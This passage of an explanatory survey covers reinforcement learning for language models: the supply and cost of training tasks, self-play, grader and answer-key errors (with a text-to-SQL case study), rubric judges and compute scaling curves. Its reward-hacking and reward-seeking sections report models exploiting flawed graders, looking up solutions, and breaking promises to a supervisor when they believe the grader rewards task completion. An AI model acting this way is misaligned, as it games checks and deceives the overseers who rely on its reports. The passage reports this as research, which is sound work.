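Variety is harder to measure, since two problems with the same pass rate can teach very different things. *CompassPlay* (2026) estimates a problem's value by comparing the change that training on it would make to the model's weights with the change that would most improve the model on a set of reference problems. The closer the two changes are in direction, the higher the problem's estimated value. In an experiment where a 7-billion-parameter model wrote its own programming tasks, rewarding it for useful tasks rather than merely difficult ones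 raised average scores by 1.5 percentage points in programming and 2.7 in mathematics. The mathematics result is uncertain because scores varied by about as much between runs.

### What a task costs

Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. A few complex software engineering tasks cost $20,000. Office tasks also need an environment, such as a working copy of a website or app. A simple copy costs about $20,000 and a good copy of a product like Slack about $300,000. Hundreds of tasks can share the same copy. Developers pay four to five times as much if they want to be the only customer.

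Leading developers can afford many tasks at these prices. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. At $1,000 each, that would buy a million tasks.

The main bottleneck was quality control. One founder said finding experts wasn't very hard, but managing them and checking their work was. A researcher at a smaller lab worried about contractors who let language models do their work. Companies that sell tasks have an incentive to stress how hard the tasks are to make, but some buyers described the same problem.

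Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that developers should pay more per task. Their company, Mechanize, sells such tasks. In August 2025 they projected what it would cost to train on one task a year later:

1. Each attempt would use about 500,000 tokens.
2. At $15 per million tokens, the price of using xAI's Grok 4, an attempt would cost $7.50.
3. With 64 attempts per task, one training run would cost $480.
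4. Developers would use each task in about five runs, for a total of $2,400.

They argued that if a developer spends $2,400 on computing for each task, it makes little sense to save money by buying $100 tasks that teach the model less. They predicted that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task.

Barber and Denain cite the $2,400 as an estimate of actual spending, but it was a forecast. The same calculation gives $480 with the 100,000 tokens per attempt that Erdil and colleagues considered typical in 2025. The calculation also uses the retail price of computing, on the grounds that the developer could have sold it to customers, but the developer's own costs are presumably lower. The broader argument makes sense if models learn much more from expensive tasks than from cheap ones, which the essay assumes but doesn't measure.

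### Why the supply shrinks

As a model improves, it outgrows its easier problems. MiniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems at secondary-school level, was once a serious challenge for AI. The best systems now routinely solve more than 99% of it, according to *Formal Conjectures* (2026).

Developers can replace easy problems with harder ones, but fewer people can write them, and a second expert of similar ability has to check them. If a problem is beyond the best experts, nobody can write the answer key, and training has to rely on an automatic check.

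There may also be few problems between the easy ones and the ones that are out of reach. Fagan, Tarquini and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Hump Problem*, studied puzzles from the Andrews–Curtis conjecture, an open problem in algebra. Each puzzle asks for a sequence of permitted moves that reduces two strings of symbols to their simplest form. A search program examining up to 10,000 positions per puzzle solved 604 out of 1,190. With 100 times as many positions it solved only 36 more, and a further tenfold increase added none. Some of the remaining 550 may have no solution, which would disprove the conjecture. The program wasn't a language model and this is only one area of mathematics, but the experiment shows that more search doesn't always solve harder problems.

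### A ladder of human supervision

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* arranges training methods on a five-level ladder according to how much people still have to do while the model learns. The main ways to get more out of the supply of problems fit onto it roughly as follows:

| Level | What people still provide during training | Way to extend the supply |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Problems and a judgment or answer for each | Repeat existing problems |
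| L1 | Problems and general criteria for grading | None (this level makes more tasks checkable) |
| L2 | Problems, but not grades | Use open research problems with a proof checker |
| L3 | Goals and limits | Let models write problems |
| L4 | Goals, safety limits and oversight | Let problems, grading and the model develop together |

### Repeating problems

The easiest option is to reuse problems. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) kept the total amount of training data fixed and varied how often each problem recurred. Moderate repetition worked well, and performance depended mainly on the total amount of data. With 100 repetitions, however, the model clearly overfitted, meaning it did worse on new problems.

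Repeating examples can also help a model learn by imitation. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that several passes over a small set of long reasoning traces can work better than one pass over a larger set with the same amount of compute.

Some problems remain unsolved even after many attempts. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,323 theorems written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. After about 4 million attempts, or roughly 150 passes through the set, the model still hadn't proved 1,346 of them.

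### Open research problems

Mathematics has many problems that no human has solved, and a proof checker can grade an answer that no human could have written. *Formal Conjectures*, a collection led by Google DeepMind, includes 1,642 open conjectures in Lean. Solving any of them would clear the third bar, humanity's best result. One DeepMind system has solved some of them, including nine posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI also used a formal statement from the collection for its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations.

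The proof checker can't verify that the Lean version of a conjecture matches what mathematicians intended, so a model can earn its reward by proving a faulty statement without answering the real question. Contributors have corrected 291 faulty statements in the collection. DeepMind regularly runs its prover AlphaProof on the collection, and people who inspect the results mostly find mistakes in the statements.

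Many open problems are also too hard to provide a training signal. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) credits two AI systems with resolving 13 of some 700 Erdős problems, or just under 2%. Success rates are much higher on some other problem sets. Google's Gemini, for example, solved six of the ten research problems in *First Proof*.

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) makes some of the harder problems usable by rewarding partial progress. It trains a model on one open problem at a time, where the aim is to improve a known numerical bound. The model writes a program that constructs a mathematical object proving a bound. A better bound earns a higher reward, so the model can learn from attempts that fall short of the record. This works only for problems with a numerical measure of progress.

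Few suitable problems exist. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) adds 113 problems with automatic checks, most of them unsolved. Open problems are therefore better used as targets than as most of a model's training material.

### Problems written by models

AlphaProof shows how well machine-made training problems can work. Translating mathematics problems into Lean by hand is very slow, so DeepMind automated the translation and produced about 80 million formal problems, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). Training gave priority to problems that AlphaProof hadn't solved or had solved only sometimes. When it faced an exceptionally hard problem, it trained only on variants of that problem. AlphaProof and a geometry system together reached silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

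Eighty million tasks would have cost $16 billion at $200 each. Cheap tasks can therefore be very effective in formal mathematics, where checking is automatic and reliable. This limits Erdil and colleagues' argument, although it may still hold for office work.

Automatic translation produces many unusable problems. Bailey and colleagues began with 5,000 machine-translated theorems and removed those that GPT-5 mini classified as unprovable because of translation errors. That left 3,323.

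Eventually, a problem-writing model that doesn't improve also stops producing useful problems. Bailey and colleagues used such a model to write practice theorems for their prover. The prover did better than with reinforcement learning alone, but it soon mastered the kinds of theorem the model could write.

Generated problems also have to be the right difficulty. Fagan and colleagues found that scrambling a solved Andrews–Curtis puzzle with random moves, like a Rubik's cube, produced puzzles that were too easy. They used a mathematical transformation to make harder ones that still had solutions, and built a set of more than 1.1 million. They solved over 100 previously unsolved puzzles, but the new training data was only partly responsible, since they had also greatly improved the search.

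### Self-play between a proposer and a solver

In self-play, the problem writer learns too. A proposer writes a problem, a solver makes several attempts, and a grader checks them. The solver earns a reward for correct answers, and the proposer for problems that are hard but not impossible. If the solver succeeds in a share $s$ of its attempts, a common reward for the proposer is

$$r = 1-s \quad \text{if } 0 < s < 1,$$

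and nothing (or a penalty) otherwise. In principle, the problems get harder as the solver improves, much as AlphaGo Zero's opponent did.

The gains from self-play have often been short-lived. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) describes rapid early progress followed by collapse, as the proposer increasingly generates trivial or unsolvable tasks.

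In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) found that the proposer's tasks must be filtered. Their model invented short Python programs and learned to predict their output. The filter accepted a program only if it ran and gave the same output twice. Accuracy rose from 14% to about 70% with the filter but fell below 1% without it, even when answers were graded against each program's actual output. The proposer had started writing programs whose output could vary from run to run, which made the grades meaningless.

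The filter prevented collapse, but progress still stopped. In one run, the model learned quickly for about 160 training steps, then more slowly until it plateaued at step 440. Late in training, less than 1% of the proposer's output was still suitable.

Lack of variety causes another kind of failure. R-Zero, an earlier self-play system, typically stopped improving or got worse after three rounds. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to problems that look different but require the same reasoning, such as one about chickens and rabbits and another about cars and wheels. Its method translates each problem into a program and penalises the proposer if the program resembles earlier ones. A 4-billion-parameter model's average on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6% to 50.7% after three rounds and 52.6% after five, while R-Zero reached 49.1%. The model kept improving for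 longer than with R-Zero, but the five rounds included only 75 training steps for the solver.

Bailey and colleagues ran self-play for 200 rounds with three copies of a model. The proposer takes a theorem that the solver hasn't proved and writes a simpler, related one. The guide scores the new theorem for relevance and clarity. Without the guide, the proposer learned to write long, convoluted theorems, and over 80% of them had conclusions of the form "A or B".

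With the full method, the estimated asymptote was 7% higher than with reinforcement learning alone. The solver also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that had never been solved with reinforcement learning alone. After 6.3 million attempts, it had proved more of the 3,323 theorems than a model with 671 billion parameters did with four attempts at each. This comparison favours the solver, a much smaller model, because it had made about 1,900 attempts per theorem, including attempts at problems the proposer invented.

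The guide contributed little, raising the estimated asymptote from 65.5% to 67.1%, and each estimate is uncertain by about one point. Showing the proposer an unsolved theorem mattered much more. When the proposer had neither a theorem to start from nor a guide, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. Gains from self-play can last a long time, but in this experiment the solver was working towards a fixed set of existing problems, and Lean checked every proof.

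Giving the proposer a theorem to start from can also encourage copying. In *CompassPlay*'s theorem-proving experiments, the theorem shown to the proposer served as the reference problem, so copying it was an easy way to earn a high reward. Near-copies eventually made up 96% of the problems eligible for training. A penalty for similarity suppressed the copying.

### Tasks that can be repeated cheaply

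Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) that a training task must also be "grindable", meaning that developers can run many attempts in parallel, each on an identical copy of the situation. Programming tasks meet this condition.

Patel thinks this helps explain why AI has been slower to learn to use websites and apps than to write code. It's easy to check whether a model ordered the right item, but Amazon would block a thousand copies of a model practising on its checkout page. Developers have to build replicas instead, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees said many are too buggy to be useful.

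Patel thinks AI models may soon be able to build good replicas themselves. He sees no similar solution for training models to start a business, win court cases or run an election campaign. Results can take months, and nobody can rerun an election with one speech changed to see whether it made a difference. If he is right, models could surpass the best programmers long before they surpass the best campaign managers.

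AI companies are betting that this won't matter. As Patel describes their view, training on millions of checkable tasks will teach models general skills, such as planning and recovering from mistakes, which they can apply to jobs that nobody can simulate. He considers it an open question whether they are right. His main evidence against their view is a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. Patel admits he may be reading too much into the remark.

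Two replies to an essay that Patel wrote in 2025 also apply to his newer argument. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that developers can break most long computer tasks into short ones that are easy to check. A model learning to prepare tax returns, for example, can practise finding receipts and filling in forms separately. His argument is convincing for taxes but less so for elections, where even experts may not know which steps helped.

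The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Mowshowitz quotes, questions whether models will always need so much repetition. He thinks people learn at work through a process much like reinforcement learning, in which they notice what went well or badly and adjust. Current models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each experience, but Greenblatt regards these as differences of degree and says models are improving at both. If this continues, models could learn from work that happens only once.

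This reply is stronger because it addresses why tasks have to be repeatable. Patel himself hopes that self-distillation could let a model learn from a week of real work. But self-distillation has so far often failed to improve models on new problems, so it's unclear how soon that will be possible.

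## Errors in the reward, and tasks with no reliable check

A good supply of problems helps little if the grader marks attempts wrongly. Reinforcement learning makes whatever earns a reward more likely, including wrong answers that the grader accepts. These errors matter most on hard problems, which a model must learn from to overtake experts.

### Why hard problems need better graders

Suppose a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, and the grader passes every correct attempt but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, the grader passes all 20 correct ones and 49 of the 980 wrong ones. So 49 of the 69 rewarded attempts, or 71%, are wrong.

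In general, if the model's true pass rate is $p$, and the grader passes a share $t$ of correct attempts and a share $f$ of wrong ones, the share of rewards that go to wrong attempts is

$$\frac{(1-p)f}{pt+(1-p)f}.$$

With a grader that passes every correct attempt, this gives:

| True pass rate | Wrong share of rewards if $f$ = 5% | Largest $f$ that keeps the wrong share at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.8% | 11% |
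| 10% | 31% | 1.2% |
| 2% | 71% | 0.23% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 0.011% |

A model can still learn when most of its rewards are wrong. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified version of GRPO and find that the direction of learning depends on $t-f$, where $t$ is the chance that a correct attempt earns the reward and $f$ is the chance that a wrong one does. In the first example, $t$ is 100% and $f$ is 5%, so training still shifts probability towards correct answers, though more slowly than with a perfect grader. Learning reverses only if $f$ is greater than $t$. Experiments with a small model on Python tasks showed the same turning point.

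This result assumes that the grader's errors are random. If all 49 wrong attempts instead use the same trick, and the trick always passes, it earns as much reward per attempt as the correct method and is more than twice as common. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, when several methods earn the same reward, the one that was most common at the start crowds out the others, which implies that the trick would displace the correct method.

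Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and also concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. In one study, reversing the rewards on 40% of questions lowered a Qwen model's final score on a mathematics benchmark only from 75.9% to 72.0%, although a Llama model collapsed when 30% were reversed. By contrast, when Egashira and colleagues used a grader that accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate grader. When a trigger word worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it.

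Programs that compare answers with an answer key mostly err by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected format. This slows learning but rarely trains the model to make mistakes. Unit tests and language-model judges more often accept wrong answers.

### When the answer key is wrong

Some earlier studies suggested that models could learn almost as well from wrong answer keys as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that about 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in one such dataset were correct. They removed these and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the rest. It scored 8 to 10 percentage points lower than the same model trained on correct answers, and no better than one rewarded only for putting an answer in the required format.

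The wrong answers in this dataset came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself, so training rewarded the model for mistakes it already tended to make. With half of the answers wrong, improved versions of GRPO did about as well as ordinary GRPO and scored more than three points below GRPO with a correct answer key.

### Correcting the data for text-to-SQL

Errors in human-written answer keys can do similar damage. The clearest example comes from text-to-SQL, the task of turning a plain-English question into a query in SQL, the language most databases use. *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (2023) introduced the main benchmark, BIRD. Each item has a question, a database, notes with background knowledge and a reference query written by a person. The usual grader runs the model's query and the reference query on the database and checks whether the results match.

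A team at the University of Illinois audited about 2,500 items from BIRD's training set. Their technical report, *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu and Choi, 2026), lists errors in 52.1% of the reference queries, 26.2% of the questions and 18.2% of the notes. One question asked about tweets with over 1,000 likes, but the reference query returned those with more than 10. Another asked for the movies with the most ratings, but the query returned only one even if several were tied.

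The team corrected the items in five stages:

1. An AI reviewer based on OpenAI's o3 looked for errors and suggested corrections.
2. An expert went through the item with a checklist before reading the AI's report, then drafted a correction.
3. A second expert checked the item and the draft independently, and a third revised the draft if the first two disagreed.
4. Three experts settled any remaining conflicts and dropped questions that the database couldn't answer.
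5. A program confirmed that the new query returned a result and that this result differed from the original query's.

The AI reviewer was right about 90.6% of the errors it reported but found only 24.5% of all errors. The experts needed checking too, since 16.2% of their first corrections failed the second expert's review.

### Changing the reward

Comparing query results can reward a wrong query even when the reference query is correct. In one example, the task was to find a customer's average spending per book order. The model's query averaged the prices of individual items instead of the order totals, but it returned the right number because each of this customer's orders contained a single item.

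To measure how often this happened, Zhu and Choi used VeriEQL, a program that checks whether two queries could give different results on some small database. On average, it rejected 32.8% of the queries that had earned a reward. Like the 71% in the earlier example, this is the share of rewards that were wrong, not the share of wrong queries that passed. It didn't fall as training went on.

The model also tended to ignore the background notes. In one item, the notes defined "sodium-free" as containing no sodium, but the model counted recipes with less than 5 units. This kind of mistake caused 8 of the 33 failures the team examined.

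The new reward addresses both problems:

$$R = \rho - 0.1\,v .$$

Here $\rho$ is 0 if the results differ, 1 if they match and VeriEQL finds no fault, and 0.8 if they match but VeriEQL shows that the queries aren't equivalent. The deduction is small because VeriEQL can't handle every query. The second term is a process reward. The model must turn each note into a requirement and check its final query against those requirements, and $v$ counts the rules it breaks. In a trial, ignoring the notes then caused only 1 of 23 failures.

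The team trained Kimi-K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, and tested it on two corrected versions of the same 498 BIRD questions. The scores are percentages, and those in the first three rows follow from the gains that Zhu and Choi report:

| Model | Only reference queries corrected | Questions and notes also corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| Original data, new reward | 74.4 | 80.0 |
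| Corrected data, ordinary reward | 88.6 | 90.0 |
| Corrected data, new reward | 91.4 | 93.8 |
| The same, with a vote over 16 answers | 93.0 | 94.2 |

The corrected data made the biggest difference. The original training set had 3.8 times as many items as the corrected one, yet training on it made the model worse. The model had learned the annotators' mistakes. For example, the SQL keyword DISTINCT prevents a query from counting the same person twice, but a model trained on uncorrected data used it correctly in only 5 of the 30 problems that required it.

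The benefit extended beyond BIRD. On two versions of another benchmark, a Qwen3 model trained on the corrected data scored 12 and 14 points higher than the same model trained on the original data.

### Did the model pass human experts?

The team compares these scores with a human score of 92.96%. *Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) says that the model exceeds this score. With a single answer per question, it did so only on the fully corrected test. On the other version, it needed the vote over 16 answers to reach 92.97%, a lead of 0.01 points on a test where one question is worth 0.2 points. The technical report more cautiously calls the model statistically indistinguishable from the human reference.

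The human and AI scores also come from different tests. BIRD's creators took the human score from their annotators' first attempts at the benchmark's test set. The annotators were data engineers and database students who had answered at least nine of ten qualifying questions correctly. The model answered corrected questions from another part of the benchmark. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) had found errors in 52.8% of those questions before correction. The team reports no human score on the corrected versions.

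A fair comparison might favour the model more. The official answers to the human test came from a later round of annotation in the same project, so a mistake all the annotators made could count as correct. Under the Illinois team's stricter standard, the annotators might have scored well below 93%.

The model has probably surpassed the typical annotator, but not a group of experts with time to check one another's work. The model's answers differed from the corrected answers, which came from successive rounds of expert review, on 6% to 7% of questions. Zhu and Choi attribute 44 of the 64 remaining failures to questions with more than one reasonable reading, which leaves 20 genuine mistakes.

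Thinking Machines, an AI company, also has a commercial interest in the claim of victory. It published Zhu and colleagues' post on its website, and the post promotes Tinker, the company's training service, which the team used. Zhu and colleagues report that the model beat two leading general-purpose models, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5, at 12% to 15% of their cost. The team has released its code and data, so others can check the results. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, a survey from November 2026, still describes the method as the first to report human-level accuracy on BIRD.

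### Reward hacking

The wrong queries in the order example passed by coincidence. Reward hacking develops when a model finds a trick that reliably passes the check without doing the task. The model may first produce the trick by chance. Each time the grader accepts it, training makes the model more likely to use it again, until the trick largely replaces real attempts at the task.

Some tricks are very simple. If the correct answer to a database question is an empty list, a query that always returns nothing earns full marks, so the Illinois team rewrote such questions. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a language-model judge tended to approve answers that opened like reasoning. By the end of training, 94% of the model's outputs were the phrase "Thought Process:".

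More capable models can hack the reward in more elaborate ways. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees described models that looked up a solution online or found it in later versions of the code they were supposed to fix. Models can also learn hacking from demonstrations. In a study reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned six models on data in which only 1.2% of the examples contained hacking. Two of the six began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

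A flawed grader doesn't always lead to hacking. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training with incomplete programming tests to training with improved ones. The incomplete tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but made practically no difference to accuracy on new tasks. A rising reward can therefore mean real progress, hacking or harmless grading errors, and developers have to test the model on new problems with a better grader to find out which.

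### Training towards the grader's judgment

Reinforcement learning may also teach a model to do whatever the grader seems to reward, which is more general than learning individual tricks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves as its developers intend whenever the grader rewards what they want.

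Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. They then gave each copy a programming task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

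The models were checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They broke the promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's behaviour depended far more on what it had learned about the grader. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 tests, the grader's influence grew during training when its preferences conflicted with those of users or OpenAI's leadership. The model's behaviour changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend was strong on some tests but uncertain on others.

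They also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, before and after another group trained it to hack rewards. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. These experiments are good evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen reward-seeking, which makes grading errors more worrying because a reward-seeking model may look for them. The experiments don't show how o3 behaved after safety training.

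### Rubrics, model judges and expert preferences

Most professional work has no answer key. For a legal memo or a business plan, developers often write a rubric, a list of criteria with a weight for each. A language model judges which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the weighted total.

Good criteria are hard to write. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026), a company's report on a model for office work, gives an example in which a memo must tell a board what it can approve now and what still needs a lawyer's clearance. A criterion that requires one particular phrase from a model answer rejects two of three complete answers. The criterion "Provides a useful forecast update for the board" accepts all three, but also accepts three answers that leave out essential points. A better criterion lists the specific decisions the memo must separate.

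Another option is to have experts choose the better of two answers. Developers then train a reward model, which gives each answer a score $r$ so that the predicted chance of an expert preferring answer $A$ to answer $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}} .$$

The experts don't have to explain what makes an answer good, but the reward model can reflect only the qualities that influenced their choices. A model trained against it for too long will also start to exploit its errors.

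Judges also have to be quite accurate. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's review, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the model worse than it was before training, while judges with at least 92% improved it. In another study, which used medical rubrics and a weak judge, 39% of the criteria the model newly got credit for early in training were not really met, and this share later rose to 65%. A stronger judge prevented the rise. But when other judges compared answers without the rubric, they still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The rubric had left out things that mattered, and a more accurate judge couldn't fix that.

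There is little direct evidence that such rewards can take a model past human experts. Paper Instruments reports an average gain of 4.1 points on six benchmarks of professional work, but compares its model only with other AI models. In Cai and colleagues' poetry experiment, which used a trained judge instead of a rubric, the model still lost three-quarters of its comparisons with the poets.

### Does an expert grader cap the model?

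An expert grader, like a critic, can help a model learn to do a task better than the expert can. Suppose an editor writes an excellent opening paragraph one time in twenty, but can recognise one every time. If training rewards only excellent openings, the model could learn to write them consistently. It could also find openings the editor would never have thought of, as long as the editor can see that they are good.

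The limit comes when the expert can no longer tell which of two answers is better. Errors the expert doesn't notice don't lower the reward, so both answers earn the same reward and training doesn't favour the better one. If the worse answer is easier to produce, the model will probably drift towards it.

The text-to-SQL experiment shows that expert errors can make a model worse. Kimi-K2.6 scored 81.4% before training and 74.4% after learning from the annotators' original answers, because the reward pushed it towards the annotators' mistakes.

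The problem may grow as models improve. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of an AI grader that worked without an answer key. It caught 68% of the wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% of those from stronger ones. It also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% for the easiest quarter. If the worst figures applied together, the grader would accept 83% of wrong answers and 51% of correct ones. Rad and colleagues' result implies that training would then make the model worse. Human graders may fail differently, but they too are likely to have the most trouble judging strong answers to hard problems.

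Developers can raise the limit by having experts check one another, as the Illinois team did. Adding more AI judges helps less because they tend to make the same mistakes. In one study, the votes of nine leading models were together worth only about two independent votes.

Automatic checks can do more, and they don't have to cover everything. In another experiment in Gupta and Joshi's review, a model generated its own answer key by majority vote, and a proof checker tested the winning answers. One model trained this way averaged 35.4 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.6 when trained with the true answers.

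## How performance rises with training compute and where it levels off

A developer with enough good problems and an accurate grader still has to decide how long to train. Several groups have measured how performance rises with compute, and their results suggest that a model's final performance is fairly easy to predict once its improvement has started to slow, but very hard to predict before then.

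### An S-shaped curve

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how performance changes with training compute. (A GPU-hour is an hour of computing on one AI chip, here an Nvidia GB200.) In most experiments, the researchers held back 1,000 of about 53,000 mathematics problems for testing and trained a model with 8 billion parameters on the rest. After every 100 training steps, the model attempted each test problem 16 times, and they recorded the average pass rate.

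They found that the pass rate follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as compute multiplies:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B} .$$

Here $C$ is the compute spent so far and $R(C)$ is the pass rate at that point. $R_0$ is the pass rate before reinforcement learning, and $A$ is the asymptote. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and $B$ determines how steeply the curve rises.

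Suppose a model starts at 0.20 and has an asymptote of 0.61, with $B = 1$ and $C_{\text{mid}}$ at 10,000 GPU-hours. After 10,000 GPU-hours it scores 0.405, halfway between its starting score and the asymptote. After 100,000 it scores 0.573, and after a million, 0.606. The first tenfold increase past the midpoint adds almost 17 percentage points, the next adds about three, and all further training adds less than half a point.

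When $B = 1$, a model needs 81 times as much compute to reach 90% of its possible gain as to reach 10%. Most of the curves in the study were steeper than this. The standard run had $B = 1.92$, which reduces the ratio to about ten.

### What raises the asymptote

Khatri and colleagues began with a method similar to GRPO and changed one part of it at a time. One of the largest effects came from using more precise, 32-bit numbers in the model's final layer, which raised the asymptote from 0.52 to 0.61. The software that generates attempts and the software that updates the weights compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Training is very sensitive to this mismatch, which the extra precision reduces.

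The loss function, the formula that turns rewards into changes to the weights, also affected where performance levelled off. GRPO and a variant called DAPO can stop learning from a token once its probability has moved too far during an update. The newer CISPO limits such a token's influence but keeps learning from it. Its asymptote was much higher than DAPO's.

Other choices mainly affected how quickly performance rose with compute. Three ways of normalising the advantages gave similar results. Runs that generated new attempts continuously, instead of alternating between generation and updates, reached about the same asymptote with less compute.

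The evidence on curriculum, the choice of which problems to train on and when, is less consistent. The paper's summary lists curriculum among the choices that mainly affect speed, but in one of its experiments, dropping problems the model already solved at least 90% of the time raised the asymptote.

Extra compute can make up for slow training, but Khatri and colleagues say in their conference slides that it can't fix a recipe with a low asymptote. Some recipes never level off. Training with GRPO became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more attempts ran past the length limit before reaching an answer.

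The researchers combined the best choices into a recipe they call ScaleRL. They then reversed one choice at a time and trained each variant for 16,000 GPU-hours. All the variants had the same asymptote to within 0.02, the margin of error the researchers had estimated from three identical runs. Going back to DAPO slowed training, but going back to lower precision made little difference.

The nine-point gain from higher precision depended on the weaker recipe in which it was first tested. With a better loss function, the 8-billion-parameter model no longer needed higher precision, although a larger model still benefited. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) lists precision and the loss function among the factors that mainly change how fast performance improves. It identifies the data, the quality of the grader and the model's architecture as factors that can change where performance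 levels off.

Increasing the scale of training had clearer effects. These are the fitted values for ScaleRL:

| Training run | Asymptote | Midpoint (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: 8 billion parameters, 768 attempts per update | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| 2,048 attempts per update | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Attempts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model | 0.710 | 4,242 |

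Larger batches and longer attempts raised the level at which performance flattened out but slowed early training, so a developer who compared settings in a short trial would have chosen the wrong ones. The larger model overtook the smaller one using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

### How well the forecasts worked

The longest run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, though on newer chips. Khatri and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out the first 1,500 because scores follow a different pattern early in training. They then let the run continue, and the later scores closely followed the forecast. The predicted asymptote was 0.645, and a fit to the whole run gave 0.655.

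This is good evidence for the sigmoid, but the test was easier than it may seem. According to the fitted curve, the model had made 93% of its possible gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. The study's other long forecasts, for the standard run and the Llama 4 Scout run, also started late, when the model had made about 90% of its gain. These results show that researchers can predict how a run will finish once it is slowing down, but not that they can predict the asymptote while scores are still rising quickly.

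The forecast also depended on choosing the right kind of curve. Researchers usually describe pretraining with a power law, in which the remaining gap shrinks by a constant factor each time compute doubles. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the same part of the long run, it predicted an asymptote of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem on every attempt. The prediction fell to 0.74 when they left out the first 5,000 GPU-hours instead of the first 1,500, while the sigmoid gave 0.645 with either cutoff.

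Bailey and colleagues used the same sigmoid in their theorem-proving experiments and measured compute by the number of attempts. They point out that nobody can observe a true asymptote, and they use the fitted value to supplement long training runs, not to replace them.

### What a fitted asymptote means

The longest run's asymptote of 0.645 is the average pass rate that one model would approach if it trained forever with one recipe on one set of problems, not a limit on AI reasoning in general. Using a different model is enough to raise the asymptote, as Llama 4 Scout's 0.71 on the same kind of problems shows. Easier test problems would also raise it. Mistakes in the answer key would lower it, because even a perfect solver would lose points on those questions.

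A single run can also have a different asymptote for each subject. When Khatri and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and programming together, the fitted asymptotes were 0.595 for mathematics and 0.615 for programming.

We can't tell from a pass rate of 0.645 alone whether the model would outperform human experts. The same score could be better than the best individual's on a very hard test and worse than a typical professional's on an easy one. A comparison would require human scores on the same problems, which the study doesn't report.

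Performance on problems like those used in training can also be a poor guide to performance on other tests. Khatri and colleagues found that scores on held-back problems and outside benchmarks generally rose together, and that larger models and longer attempts improved both. But in runs with small batches, benchmark scores stopped improving while scores on the held-back problems were still rising.

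### Model size and repeated problems

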